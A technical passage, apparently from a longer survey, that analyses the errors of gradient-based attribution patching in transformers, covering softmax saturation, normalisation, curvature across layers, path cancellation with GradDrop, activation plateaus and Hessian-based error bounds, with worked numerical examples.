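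A zero gradient correctly predicts the effect of removing one score here, but not the effect of changing both. For example, suppose the third position has a weight of 0.01 and the other two have 0.495 each. The gradient for each of the first two scores is 0.495 × 0.01 = 0.00495. If both scores fall by 10, the estimated drop in the output is 0.099, but the true drop is 0.986. The estimate is too small because the two positions act as one saturated position. When their scores move together, their combined weight follows a sigmoid, whose slope at a weight of 0.99 is only 0.99 × 0.01.

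The AtP* correction handles this case when a patched query lowers both attention scores, because it recomputes all the weights for that query. It doesn't help when two keys are patched one at a time. Patching either key moves the weight to the other position, so the recomputed effect is correctly close to zero and neither key gets a high attribution score.

Edin and colleagues instead change only the backward pass, to approximate the effect of changing several scores together. This is part of their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM). The backward pass recalculates the softmax after dividing the scores by a temperature greater than 1, which makes the weights more even. At a temperature of 2, the weights 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. The formula above then gives 0.031 for each of the first two scores, about six times as much as before, because the third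 position, whose value differs from the other two, now has more weight.

The temperature has no theoretical derivation. Edin and colleagues developed the technique by testing what best approximated joint removal, and chose a temperature of 2 from results for one model on two datasets. They do prove that the ordinary gradient becomes small when every position with a weight above some threshold ε has the same m. The gradient for each of these positions' scores is then at most ε · sⱼ times the sum of |mⱼ − mₖ| over the remaining positions. In the three-position example with ε = 0.01, the bound equals the gradient, 0.00495.

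To test whether this happens in real models, they took the 1% of attention weights with the largest first-order contributions and kept those with at least two positions above 0.01. They counted a case as self-repair if the gradients m at these positions had a standard deviation below 10% of their mean. Every input contained such cases, on average between 65 and 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on thresholds chosen for convenience, but removing attention scores in these cases gives more direct evidence. In Llama-3.2 1B, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

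GIM's higher scores are appropriate if the patch of interest changes all the redundant positions. Edin and colleagues assume that it always does, which they call a naive assumption. An activation that feeds only one of two redundant keys can't lower the output by itself, but GIM may still give it a high score.

### When the gradient on an attention weight changes sign

AtP* still assumes that the output depends almost linearly on the attention weights. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against this for individual examples in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*. They study words that a model can translate correctly only by using the context, such as an English pronoun whose German translation depends on the gender of an earlier noun. They force an attention head to put a chosen share of its attention on the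 relevant context word.

One experiment varied the attention weight on a context word in three heads, setting it to eleven values between 0.01 and 0.99 and computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight each time. If the loss were linear in the weight, the gradient would stay the same. On single examples, the gradient rose and fell and sometimes changed sign, so more attention to the context word could reduce the loss at one setting and increase it at another. A first-order estimate made at one setting can therefore have the wrong sign for a large change in the weight.

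The curvature behind this result must come from the later layers or from the loss. Softmax saturation can't explain it, because the gradients are taken with respect to the weights that come out of the softmax. The loss has a kink because it is zero whenever the correct word is more likely than the wrong one, and otherwise depends on how far the wrong word's probability exceeds the correct word's.

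Maka and colleagues found that the gradients, when aggregated over the dataset, changed steadily in one direction as the attention share increased. This makes the gradient more useful for ranking heads over many examples. The estimate is still not exact, because even the aggregated gradient varies with the attention share, and aggregation doesn't improve the estimate for any one sentence. Maka and colleagues use the gradients to choose heads, which they then test with the actual intervention.

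### Normalisation

A transformer keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream, and every attention head and MLP layer adds its output to it. A normalisation step rescales this vector before each layer uses it. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. RMSNorm, which Llama 3 uses, leaves out the subtraction, and in both methods the division is the only nonlinear step.

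The simplest version divides a vector by its length. The vector x = (3, 4) has length 5, so the output is (0.6, 0.8). Let M be the first output coordinate, x₁/‖x‖. Its slopes are

- ∂M/∂x₁ = x₂²/‖x‖³ = 16/125 = 0.128
- ∂M/∂x₂ = −x₁x₂/‖x‖³ = −12/125 = −0.096

The table compares two estimates of the effect of setting each coordinate to zero with the true effect. The first estimate uses these slopes. The second freezes the denominator by treating the length as a constant 5, so M = x₁/5.

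| Coordinate removed | New vector | New M | True effect | Gradient estimate | Frozen denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 3 | (0, 4) | 0 | −0.6 | −0.384 | −0.6 |
| x₂ = 4 | (3, 0) | 1 | +0.4 | +0.384 | 0 |

Freezing the denominator gives the exact change in M when x₁ is set to zero, because the numerator is then zero whatever the denominator is. It is not exact for partial changes. Halving x₁ changes M by −0.249, while the gradient predicts −0.192 and the frozen denominator predicts −0.3.

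For x₂, the gradient is nearly right, while freezing the denominator misses the effect completely. The second coordinate influences M only through the vector's length. Removing this coordinate shortens the vector, so dividing by the length makes the first coordinate larger. Edin and colleagues regard this as another form of self-repair and freeze the denominator to exclude it. Whether 0 is a better score than 0.384 therefore depends on whether the explanation should include the rescaling.

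### Why gradient times input sums to zero

The two gradient estimates in the table cancel exactly. This happens for any differentiable function that is scale-invariant, meaning that M(cx) = M(x) for every c > 0:

1. Hold x fixed and let h(c) = M(cx). Scale invariance means that h is constant, so h′(c) = 0.
2. By the chain rule, h′(c) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂M/∂xᵢ, with the slopes taken at cx.
3. Setting c = 1 gives Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂M/∂xᵢ = 0, which is the sum of gradient times input.

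The layers after the normalisation make no difference, because any function of x/‖x‖ is also scale-invariant. In GPT-2, the whole residual stream passes through a final LayerNorm before the model computes its output. Gradient times input over that final stream therefore sums to almost zero, whatever the output is. The sum can differ at earlier points, because part of the signal bypasses each earlier normalisation step.

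The same argument explains the doubling in products. If multiplying every input by c multiplies the output by cᵏ, then h(c) = cᵏM(x), and gradient times input sums to h′(1) = kM(x). For a product of two inputs, k is 2, so the sum is twice the output, which is 12 for the gated neuron and 360 for the query and key. For a ReLU network without biases, k is 1 and the sum equals the output. For normalisation, k is 0 and the attributions sum to zero.

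LayerNorm adds a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so it isn't perfectly scale-invariant. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that the sum of the attribution scores before the division is ε/(ε + variance) times the sum after it. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 remains. The paper also derives how the total changes across an attention head. If the attention scores and token vectors both average to zero under the attention weights, the total changes by twice their gradient-weighted covariance, with the factor of two arising because each attention score is a product of a query and a key.

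An individual score can be accurate even when the scores sum to zero. In the example, the score for x₂ is off by only 0.016. But the sum is wrong as an estimate of the effect of removing both coordinates. With a small ε, setting them to zero lowers M from 0.6 to 0, while the gradient predicts no change.

### How much error normalisation causes in practice

A patch that only lengthens or shortens the residual stream has a gradient estimate of zero, which is correct because the division removes any change in length. The error can be larger when a patch shrinks the stream and also changes its direction. Suppose x goes from (0, 5) to (0.5, 0.5). The slope for the first coordinate is 1/5, so the estimate is 0.1. But the new vector is much shorter, so the division magnifies the 0.5, and M rises by 0.707.

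This is consistent with Nanda's observation that attribution patching is fairly accurate for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, and poor for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. But large patches also cause larger changes in the inputs to every other nonlinearity, so the observation doesn't show that normalisation is the cause.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing LayerNorm from GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation with a constant in one LayerNorm at a time and briefly trained the model after each replacement so it could adapt. For comparison, they trained a second copy for the same number of steps with LayerNorm intact.

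Baroni and colleagues then compared attribution patching with activation patching on 480 prompts of the "John and Mary" kind, replacing the residual stream before each layer. The version without LayerNorm had about the same errors as the comparison copy. On average it was slightly worse, with an improvement per layer of −0.026 and a standard deviation of 0.082. If LayerNorm were the main cause of the error, removing it should have made the errors much smaller. They conclude that the error probably comes from other nonlinearities.

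The experiment covers one small model, one task and only residual-stream patches. It also can't measure how much error LayerNorm causes in the original GPT-2, because training without it changed how the model works. For example, the share of attention heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell from 55% to 45%. Such changes could have added errors elsewhere that offset the gain from removing LayerNorm.

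Baroni and colleagues also measured the error from freezing the denominator. They calculated an attention head's direct effect on the score of the correct next word in GPT-2 Small in two ways. One used the recorded LayerNorm scale, while the other subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputed the scale. The average difference was 49% of the average true effect. The difference was zero in the version of the model without LayerNorm, where the scale is constant.

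One attention head is a small part of the residual stream, but removing it changes the normalisation scale applied to the rest. If the rest of the stream contributes 10 to a word's score, a 2% change in scale shifts the score by 0.2. For a head that contributes 0.4, this is an error of half the head's contribution.

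## How the error forms across layers

A patched activation usually passes through many nonlinear steps before it reaches the output. Each step adds its own error, and later steps enlarge, shrink or cancel the changes from earlier ones. The simplest case is one unit followed by the rest of the network.

### One unit and the network after it

Let f(z) be the output of a unit and let G be the function that the rest of the network applies to it, so that M = G(f(z)). By the chain rule, the slope of M is G′ · f′. Differentiating once more gives

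M″ = G′ · f″ + G″ · (f′)²

For a small δ, the error is about ½M″δ², and M″ is the sum of two terms. The first is the unit's curvature multiplied by the slope of the rest of the network. The second is the curvature of the rest of the network multiplied by the square of the unit's slope, since that slope determines how far the unit's output moves.

An exact version holds for changes of any size. Patching z and patching f(z) have the same true effect, so the two errors differ only by the difference between the estimates:

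error at the pre-activation = error at the post-activation + G′ · [f(z + δ) − f(z) − f′(z) · δ].

The bracket is the error of the isolated unit.

When the input to the GELU unit moves from −3 to 2 and the rest of the network is slightly curved, with G(h) = h + 0.1h², the true effect on the output is 2.34. The pre-activation estimate is −0.06, an error of 2.40. The post-activation estimate is 1.96, an error of 0.38. The difference between the two errors, 2.02, comes from the unit's own nonlinearity and makes up 84% of the pre-activation error.

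The second derivative at the starting point captures almost none of this. There, f″ is −0.03 and (f′)² is 0.00014, so ½M″δ² is −0.39, which has the wrong sign. Saturation masks the curvature of later layers as well as the unit's own, because the second derivative multiplies the later layers' curvature by the square of the unit's small slope.

With three steps in a row, M = k(g(f(z))) and the second derivative has three terms:

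M″ = k′g′ · f″ + k′ · g″ · (f′)² + k″ · (g′f′)²

Each step's curvature is multiplied by the slopes of all later steps and the squared slopes of all earlier ones. If many slopes exceed 1, these products grow quickly with depth. Zhang and Wang cite this growth as a reason for not stating an error theorem for a whole network. Their guarantees cover one component, one input and one patch.

### Is the curvature local or downstream?

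Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the network's response to the patch, and little from the nonlinearity at the patched component. They tested seven models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, ranging from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. On factual prompts, they replaced one token with a random one and used the log-probability of the correct next token as M. They sampled 256 neurons per layer.

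The evidence comes from three findings about pre-activation neurons. Across three model families, the second derivative of M was 2 to 66 times as large as the unit's own f″(z). The correlation between the two was 0.04. The local correction ½f″(z)δ² produced errors above 750%.

All three comparisons use f″, but the chain rule contains G′ · f″. If everything after the unit were linear, G″ would be zero and the unit would be the only source of curvature, yet M″ would still differ from f″ by the factor G′. That factor can have any size and varies between neurons, which also weakens the correlation. G′ would have to vary a great deal to bring the correlation down to 0.04 without curvature from later layers. A linear path multiplies the neuron's curvature by G′ and adds none of its own, which undercuts Zhang and Wang's further argument that network curvature should inherit little from the neuron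 because most of the path after it is linear.

The 750% figure is hard to reconcile with the reported gap. In Pythia-410M, correcting with the network's full second derivative cut the median error of these neurons from 35.2% to 11.7%, so ½M″δ² must account for most of the error. If f″ were at most half of M″, the local correction would be at most half the correct size, and even with the wrong sign it could raise the error only to about 50%. An error of 750% requires a correction many times too large. Leaving out a G′ well below 1 would produce one. With G′ = 0.05, the local term is 20 times too large. Both figures could still be right if they reflect different neurons, for example if a few neurons with extreme network curvature determine the gap.

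A fair local correction would be ½G′f″δ². It needs no extra computation, because G′ is the gradient at the post-activation and the same backward pass produces it. Zhang and Wang's own measurements allow a more direct test, since they ran attribution patching both before and after the activation function. These are the median errors, relative to the true effect:

| Patched component | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B | GPT-2 Small | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B |
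|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | 4.1% | – | 5.1% | 5.4% | 7.4% |
| Neuron, pre-activation | 35.2% | 35.4% | 32.8% | – | – |
| Neuron, post-activation | 4.3% | 6.2% | – | – | – |
| Output of a whole MLP layer | – | – | – | 45.6% | – |
| Residual stream | 45.4% | – | 42.1% | – | – |

Moving the attribution from the pre-activation to the post-activation removes only the neuron's own contribution to the error. This reduces the median error by a factor of eight in Pythia-410M and nearly six in Pythia-2.8B. For a typical neuron, most of the error therefore comes from its own activation function, which contradicts the diagnosis. Later layers may still contribute more of the error for a minority of neurons, which the medians don't rule out.

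The diagnosis does hold by construction for attention head outputs and the residual stream, because a head adds its output to the residual stream without a further nonlinearity, so any error must arise later. The objection also doesn't apply to Zhang and Wang's proposed remedy, because it uses a Hessian-vector product to obtain the full second derivative, M″, which includes both terms whichever is larger.

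They also suggest that earlier fixes fail because they use only local curvature. But the AtP* method of Kramár and colleagues also uses the gradient of everything after the softmax.

### Large components and important ones

The table also supports Nanda's observation that attribution patching is less accurate for large components. The median error is 4% to 7% for a head and over 40% for the residual stream. Kramár and colleagues likewise expect gradient-based estimates to do worse on whole layers, though their experiments cover only small components.

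Most components have little effect and little error, so the median error can be low even when the components that matter have large errors. For heads in Pythia-410M on factual prompts, the median error is 4.1%, but the five heads with the largest true effects have an average error of 69% of the range of true effects. The two percentages have different denominators, so they aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is consistent with a later paper. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that four components account for 80% of the total error in a GPT-2 example.

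Depth also matters, at least in GPT-2. Zhang and Wang estimated how fast the curvature changes along each head's patch. The median was 0.065 in the first layer, between 0.001 and 0.002 in the middle layers, and 0.0001 in the last. We would expect this decline if each layer between a head and the output adds curvature. But Gemma-2-2B showed no steady decline, so the pattern may not be general.

### When effects along different paths cancel

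Even a small error in estimating each layer's response can make an estimate badly wrong if the true effect is a small difference between large direct and indirect effects. A component affects the output directly because its output stays in the residual stream until the end, and indirectly because later layers read that output and respond to it. Some of these responses counteract the change. Backup heads do this, and *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that later layers partly repair some perturbations of the stream.

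Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient estimates the direct effect correctly but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the estimates are 1.00 and −0.9975. Their sum is 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true total. A 5% underestimate would give 0.0975, about twice the true total, and follow-up patching would correct it.

The relative error in the total is the relative error in the indirect effect multiplied by the ratio of the indirect effect to the total. Here that is 5% × 19 = 95%. The absolute error is only 0.0475, which is small compared with the direct effect, but it moves a component with a real effect of 0.05 far down the ranking.

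Kramár and colleagues looked for this cancellation among neurons in Pythia-12B, on the prompt about Barcelona's country. They divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect, ignoring signs. A ratio well above 1 means that indirect effects offset most of the direct one. Among neurons with any direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77. Three neurons stood out because ordinary attribution patching badly underestimated their effects and a modified version recovered them. Their ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. At a ratio of 12.2, an error of 8% or 9% in the indirect effect is enough to bring the estimate to zero. The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so any cancellation must be between indirect paths. These three neurons show that the problem occurs, but three neurons on one prompt pair are thin evidence for how common it is.

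### GradDrop

The modified version is GradDrop, the second part of AtP*. It breaks up cancellations by leaving out one layer's response at a time:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt as usual.
2. Choose a layer and, in the backward pass, set the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero. The gradient still flows past the layer along the stream. This is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its clean value.
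3. Compute the attribution of every component with this altered gradient.
4. Repeat for each of the model's L layers, which gives L estimates per component.
5. Add up their absolute values and divide by L − 1.

The divisor is L − 1 because the estimate for the component's own layer is always zero. Dropping that layer also removes the component's contribution to the stream.

The component above has estimated direct and indirect effects of 1.00 and −0.9975. If it is in a 12-layer model and its whole indirect effect passes through one later layer, dropping that layer leaves only the direct effect, 1.00. Dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten layers leaves the estimate at 0.0025. The score is therefore (1.00 + 10 × 0.0025)/11 = 0.093. This is nearly twice the true effect of 0.05, but the component now ranks high enough to be worth patching.

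The one informative estimate has less weight in a deeper model. With 80 layers, the same component would score 0.015, six times the ordinary estimate but below the true effect.

Kramár and colleagues explain GradDrop by splitting the gradient into a sum over paths, where each path is a set of layers that the signal passes through. Dropping a layer removes every path that includes it. Most components' effects don't depend on most layers, so most of the L estimates equal the ordinary one, and the score can't fall far below the ordinary estimate's size. With 36 layers, of which five later ones matter to a component, the score is at least 30/35, or 86%, of that size. The score can rise far above the ordinary estimate only if large contributions cancel, and they think it is unlikely to more than roughly triple. In their experiments, GradDrop either reduced the number of underestimated components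 or left it unchanged.

GradDrop takes L extra backward passes, or about half that compute if the implementation reuses intermediate results. It is most useful for a single pair of prompts. Cancellation requires a close balance that usually doesn't hold for other pairs, so averaging scores over many pairs already recovers many of the affected components. Kramár and colleagues recommend omitting GradDrop for such averages.

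Zhang and Wang compared their own correction with AtP* on Pythia-410M. AtP* reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.9% for heads and from 35.2% to 33.8% for pre-activation neurons. But they wrote their own implementation of AtP*, and they describe its GradDrop step as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes under the patch. The published method drops whole layers in turn, regardless of how the patch affects them. It also averages absolute values to produce scores for ranking, so numerical error isn't a natural test of it. And Kramár and colleagues score neurons at the post-activation, which avoids most of the 35% error.

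### Patching several components at once

Cancellation concerns the different effects of one component. When a patch changes several components, their interactions matter too, as in the earlier product M = a₁a₂. For components i and j with changes δᵢ and δⱼ,

joint effect = Δᵢ + Δⱼ + δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ + higher-order terms,

where Hᵢⱼ is the off-diagonal block of the Hessian for that pair. Two components needn't be multiplied together for this block to be nonzero. It is enough that both feed the same nonlinear unit.

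Suppose that ten components each add 0.1 to the pre-activation of a GELU unit that starts at 0:

| Patch | First-order estimate | True effect | Error as share of true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component | 0.050 | 0.054 | 7% |
| All ten | 0.500 | 0.841 | 41% |

The ten separate effects sum to 0.54, so 0.30 of the joint effect comes from interactions. To second order, each of the 45 pairs contributes 0.1 × 0.798 × 0.1 = 0.008, for a total of 0.36, and higher-order terms reduce this to 0.30. Measuring each of the ten effects exactly with activation patching would still miss the interactions, since they don't appear in any single measurement.

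The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components, so GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. Zhang and Wang therefore limit their guarantee to components patched one at a time, and note that patching components jointly adds off-diagonal terms.

Errors in separate estimates can also accumulate when the estimates are summed. Zhang and colleagues found that many components' errors on a given prompt share a sign. If 100 errors of size 0.01 had random signs, their sum would typically be about 0.1 in size, but if they all had the same sign, it would be 1. The errors also recur across prompts of the same task, so averaging over prompts doesn't remove them.

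The effects of components in different layers can fail to add up even when the model is linear. Let a₂ be a copy of a₁, and let M = a₂. Patching a₁ from 0 to 1 raises M by 1, and so does patching a₂ from 0 to 1. Patching both also raises M by only 1, because the patch on a₂ overwrites the value copied from a₁. Adding the two separate effects gives 2 because it counts the same signal twice, at two points on its way to the output.

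Kramár and colleagues studied a method that takes less compute than patching components one at a time, but spreads interactions across components. It patches random subsets, in which each component appears with probability p, and subtracts the average effect of subsets without a given component from the average effect of subsets with it. If components interact only in pairs, this difference is the component's own effect plus p times the sum of its interactions. In the earlier example of M = a₁a₂, where zeroing either factor or both lowers M by 6, the interaction is +6. With p = ½, each factor scores −6 + 3 = −3, so the scores add up to the correct joint effect but no longer match the effect of zeroing one factor alone. A small p keeps the scores close to the separate effects.

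### Activation plateaus

Experiments on the residual stream point to a nonlinearity that many units produce together, larger than the curvature from the identifiable steps described so far. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, proposed that small perturbations to real activations should barely change the output, leaving a flat "plateau" around each activation. They reasoned that a network may store more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere and later layers need to suppress the resulting noise.

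Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, tested this in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They recorded the last token's residual stream after the first layer for two prompts, then moved from one activation to the other in 50 steps. At each step, they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final residual stream had moved.

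For dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in", the output of Qwen2-0.5B hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The difference between the scores of the two likely next words followed the same pattern, so the jump also appears in the kind of number that attributions explain. For similar prompts, such as two ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was close to linear.

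A first-order estimate fails across such a jump for the same reason it fails for a saturated unit. Suppose M follows the curve σ(20(t − 0.5)) as t goes from 0 to 1 along the path between two activations. The true change is very close to 1. The slope at the start gives an estimate of 0.0009, about 1,100 times too small, and adding the second-order term raises it only to 0.01. Taking the gradient on the other prompt doesn't help, because the curve is flat at that end too.

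The same curve shows how plateaus cause interactions. If four components each supply a quarter of the change, patching any one of them raises M by only 0.007, while patching all four raises it by 1. A near-zero estimate for each component is therefore reasonable for a single patch but useless for predicting the effect of patching all four together. This may partly explain why attribution patching works well for single heads and poorly for the whole stream, although nobody has tested whether plateaus are responsible.

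Between two dissimilar prompts, Janiak and colleagues typically saw a single jump, although hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign. Individual kinks therefore don't explain the jump, and most evidently have little effect on the output on their own. In randomly initialised models the path was close to linear, and the jump became sharper with more training and in larger models. Training therefore produces the pattern, and the curvature of an activation function doesn't predict it. Janiak and colleagues describe their evidence on the size of the regions as indirect.

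The error also depends on how many layers separate the patch from the output. Patching after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B gave a smoother curve, but it still had a clear jump. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, also found that plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie between the patch and the measurement. Estimates for early layers are therefore the most prone to this error.

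Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured where plateaus end in six models. They rotated an early activation towards a chosen direction and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the model passed a threshold. Some of these directions were average differences between activations on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The models were less robust along these directions than along mixtures of two of them.

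A response that depends only on a quadratic expression such as δᵀHδ has elliptical level curves, so it can't produce the preference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted a more general curve with an exponent p, where p = 2 gives an ellipse. They found p to be about 2.3 for the matched-prompt directions and about 2 for random ones. The departure from an ellipse is modest. With p = 2.3 and two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture needs a sine of the angle about 5% larger than either direction alone to produce the same response. For attributions, the existence of the flat region matters more than its exact shape.

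It is unclear how general plateaus are. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, while Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report plateaus in Gemma-2-9B using a different kind of perturbation. Plateaus may also be specific to activations that the model itself produces. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a small number of active features. These artificial activations did not have plateaus like those around real activations. A gradient taken at an artificial baseline may therefore differ greatly from one taken at a nearby real activation.

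## Worst-case bounds from curvature

A plateau or a cancellation can make a first-order estimate wrong by a factor of a thousand, and this error can't be detected from the estimate alone. A worst-case bound would help by giving a number that |E| provably can't exceed. The bound for a single unit, ½ · L · δ², has a direct counterpart for whole networks, but it is hard to find a value of L small enough to make the bound informative.

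### Taylor's theorem with a remainder

Suppose that M has continuous second derivatives on the straight segment from a to a + δ. Taylor's theorem then gives the error exactly, in two forms:

- **Lagrange form:** E = ½ δᵀH(a + θδ)δ, for some θ between 0 and 1
- **Integral form:** E = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) δᵀH(a + tδ)δ dt

In the Lagrange form, the error is the second-order term with the Hessian evaluated at an unknown point on the segment, as in the remainder that Molchanov and colleagues neglected. The integral form adds up the curvature along the whole path. Curvature near the start has more weight because a change in slope there affects the rest of the path.

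The spectral norm ‖H‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian, and the size of δᵀHδ is never more than ‖H‖ · ‖δ‖². If ‖H‖ is at most L everywhere on the segment, the integral form gives

|E| ≤ L‖δ‖² ∫₀¹ (1 − t) dt = ½ · L · ‖δ‖².

The Hessian at the starting point doesn't determine L. For the GELU unit that moves from −3 to 2, the second derivative is only −0.03 at the start but reaches 0.798 on the way.

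A bound smaller than |D| guarantees that the estimate has the right sign. A larger bound leaves even the sign open.

### A network with 100 units

Consider a network with one hidden layer of 100 GELU units, each with an output weight of 0.1. Each unit j has an input weight vector wⱼ, and these vectors are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. The input changes by a vector δ of length 1.

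Treating each unit separately gives one bound on the error. The change moves the pre-activation of unit j by wⱼ · δ, which is at most 1 in absolute value. The unit's error is then at most ½ × 0.798 = 0.399, or 0.0399 after multiplying by the output weight. Summing over 100 units gives a bound of 3.99.

The other way uses the Hessian of the whole network:

H = Σⱼ 0.1 · f″(zⱼ) · wⱼwⱼᵀ

Because the vectors wⱼ are orthonormal, the nonzero eigenvalues of H are 0.1 · f″(zⱼ). None is larger than 0.0798, so the error is at most ½ × 0.0798 = 0.040.

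The first bound is 100 times larger because it lets every pre-activation move by 1 at the same time. The bound on each unit's error depends on the square of its movement, and for a single δ of length 1, the squares of the 100 movements add up to at most 1. Such a δ can move one pre-activation by 1 or all of them by 0.1, but it can't move them all by 1.

The smaller bound is almost exact. If every pre-activation starts at 0 and δ moves each by 0.1, the output rises by 0.5398. The first-order estimate is 0.5, so the error is 0.0398.

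The matrix norm gives a tighter bound only because the units respond to different directions. If all 100 units had the same input weights, a δ along that shared weight vector would move every pre-activation by 1. The error could then reach 3.41, and both methods would give a bound of 3.99.

*Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) derives upper and lower bounds on the Hessian of a network with one hidden layer from the range of f″ and the sign of each output weight. GELU's second derivative lies between −0.108 and 0.798. In the 100-unit network, E is therefore between −0.005 and 0.040, so the estimate is at most 0.040 too low or 0.005 too high.

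### Building bounds for deeper networks

In a deeper network, the Hessian has no such simple formula, so researchers build a bound from one layer to the next. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, use two numbers for each function. Its slope bound S limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. Its curvature bound C limits how fast the gradient can change. If a network applies g first and then f, the combination has a curvature bound of

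C_g · S_f + C_f · S_g².

This is the worst-case version of the earlier formula M″ = G′ · f″ + G″ · (f′)². Applying it repeatedly gives a bound for any number of layers. If every layer has the same slope bound S and a curvature bound of 1, the bound for K layers is S^(K−1) · (1 + S + … + S^(K−1)):

| Layers | S = 1 | S = 1.1 | S = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.2 | 120 |
| 12 | 12 | 61 | 8.4 million |
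| 48 | 48 | 85,000 | 4 × 10²⁸ |

The bound grows in proportion to depth when the slope bound S is 1, and exponentially when S is above 1. A transformer layer adds its output to its input, so the simplest slope bound for the sum is 1 plus the layer's own slope bound. This total is above 1 unless the layer's output is constant.

The real curvature may grow much more slowly than the bound, because multiplying slope bounds assumes that each layer receives the change in the direction it stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the opposite. Each has a slope bound of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged.

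The same loss of information occurs within a layer. For the 100-unit network, four ways of combining the weights give four different bounds:

| What the calculation uses | Bound on ‖H‖ | Bound on \|E\| |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norms of the weight matrices | 79.8 | 39.9 |
| Separate bounds for the units, added up | 7.98 | 3.99 |
| Spectral norms of the weight matrices | 0.798 | 0.399 |
| Spectral norm after combining the weights | 0.0798 | 0.040 |

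Dombrowski and colleagues use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, in their theorem for deep networks. It is easy to compute but has the same value for 100 perpendicular weight vectors as it would if they all pointed the same way. The basic layer bound of Entesari and colleagues uses spectral norms, and is ten times too large here because it handles the output weights separately from the input weights. Their refined version multiplies the two sets of weights together before taking the norm, which recovers 0.040.

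A similar idea makes the bound grow less with depth. Entesari and colleagues split each activation function into a linear part and a remainder. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so tanh(z) is z/2 plus a remainder with slopes between −½ and ½. The linear parts of successive layers combine into a single matrix, whose norm reflects any cancellation between layers.

The resulting slope bound is never worse than the plain product of norms, but it may be only slightly better. In a two-layer example from Sharifi and Fazlyab, the plain bound is 6.22, their version of the split gives 6.09, and the best possible split gives 5.96. Both papers also assume activation functions that never decrease, such as tanh and sigmoid. GELU and SiLU, the usual choices in language models, do not meet this condition.

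### Bounds for a limited region

A bound that holds for every input has to allow for the steepest and most curved parts of every activation function. Most explanations concern a change from one known point, so they don't need such a general bound.

Entesari and colleagues use this fact in an "anchored" constant, which compares the gradient at every other point with the gradient at one fixed point. For GELU anchored at −3, the slope changes by at most 0.274 per unit of distance from that point, compared with a maximum of 0.798 between any two points. The bound ½ · L · δ² still holds with the smaller constant. For the move from −3 to 2, anchoring lowers the curvature bound from 9.97 to 3.42, which is also below the slope bound of 5.70. The true error is 2.02. They found that anchoring also substantially improved their bounds for whole networks trained to recognise handwritten digits.

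Sharifi and Fazlyab instead restrict the input to a region around a known point:

1. Calculate the range of values that each pre-activation can take in the region.
2. Find the largest slope and the largest |f″| of each activation function within its range.
3. For each layer, bound how strongly a change in the input can move the layer's pre-activations, and how strongly a change in its post-activations can move the output.
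4. Square the first of these bounds, multiply it by the second and by the layer's largest |f″|, and add up the results for all the layers.

A curvature bound L improves on a slope bound S only when the change δ is small enough. A slope bound alone gives |Δ| ≤ S‖δ‖. Using the gradient and the curvature bound instead gives |Δ| ≤ ‖∇M‖ · ‖δ‖ + ½L‖δ‖², which is at least as tight as long as ‖δ‖ is no more than 2(S − ‖∇M‖)/L. For the 100-unit network with every pre-activation at 0, this limit is about 15.8. A larger L lowers the limit, so a loose curvature bound is useful only for very small changes.

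Sharifi and Fazlyab tested their Hessian bounds on random networks with two inputs, one output and two to eight layers of 32 units. The bounds were tighter than plain products of norms, and took much less time to compute than those from a more precise method based on semidefinite programming. However, they compared the bounds with other upper bounds, not with the true maximum of the Hessian norm, so the results don't show how loose the bounds are.

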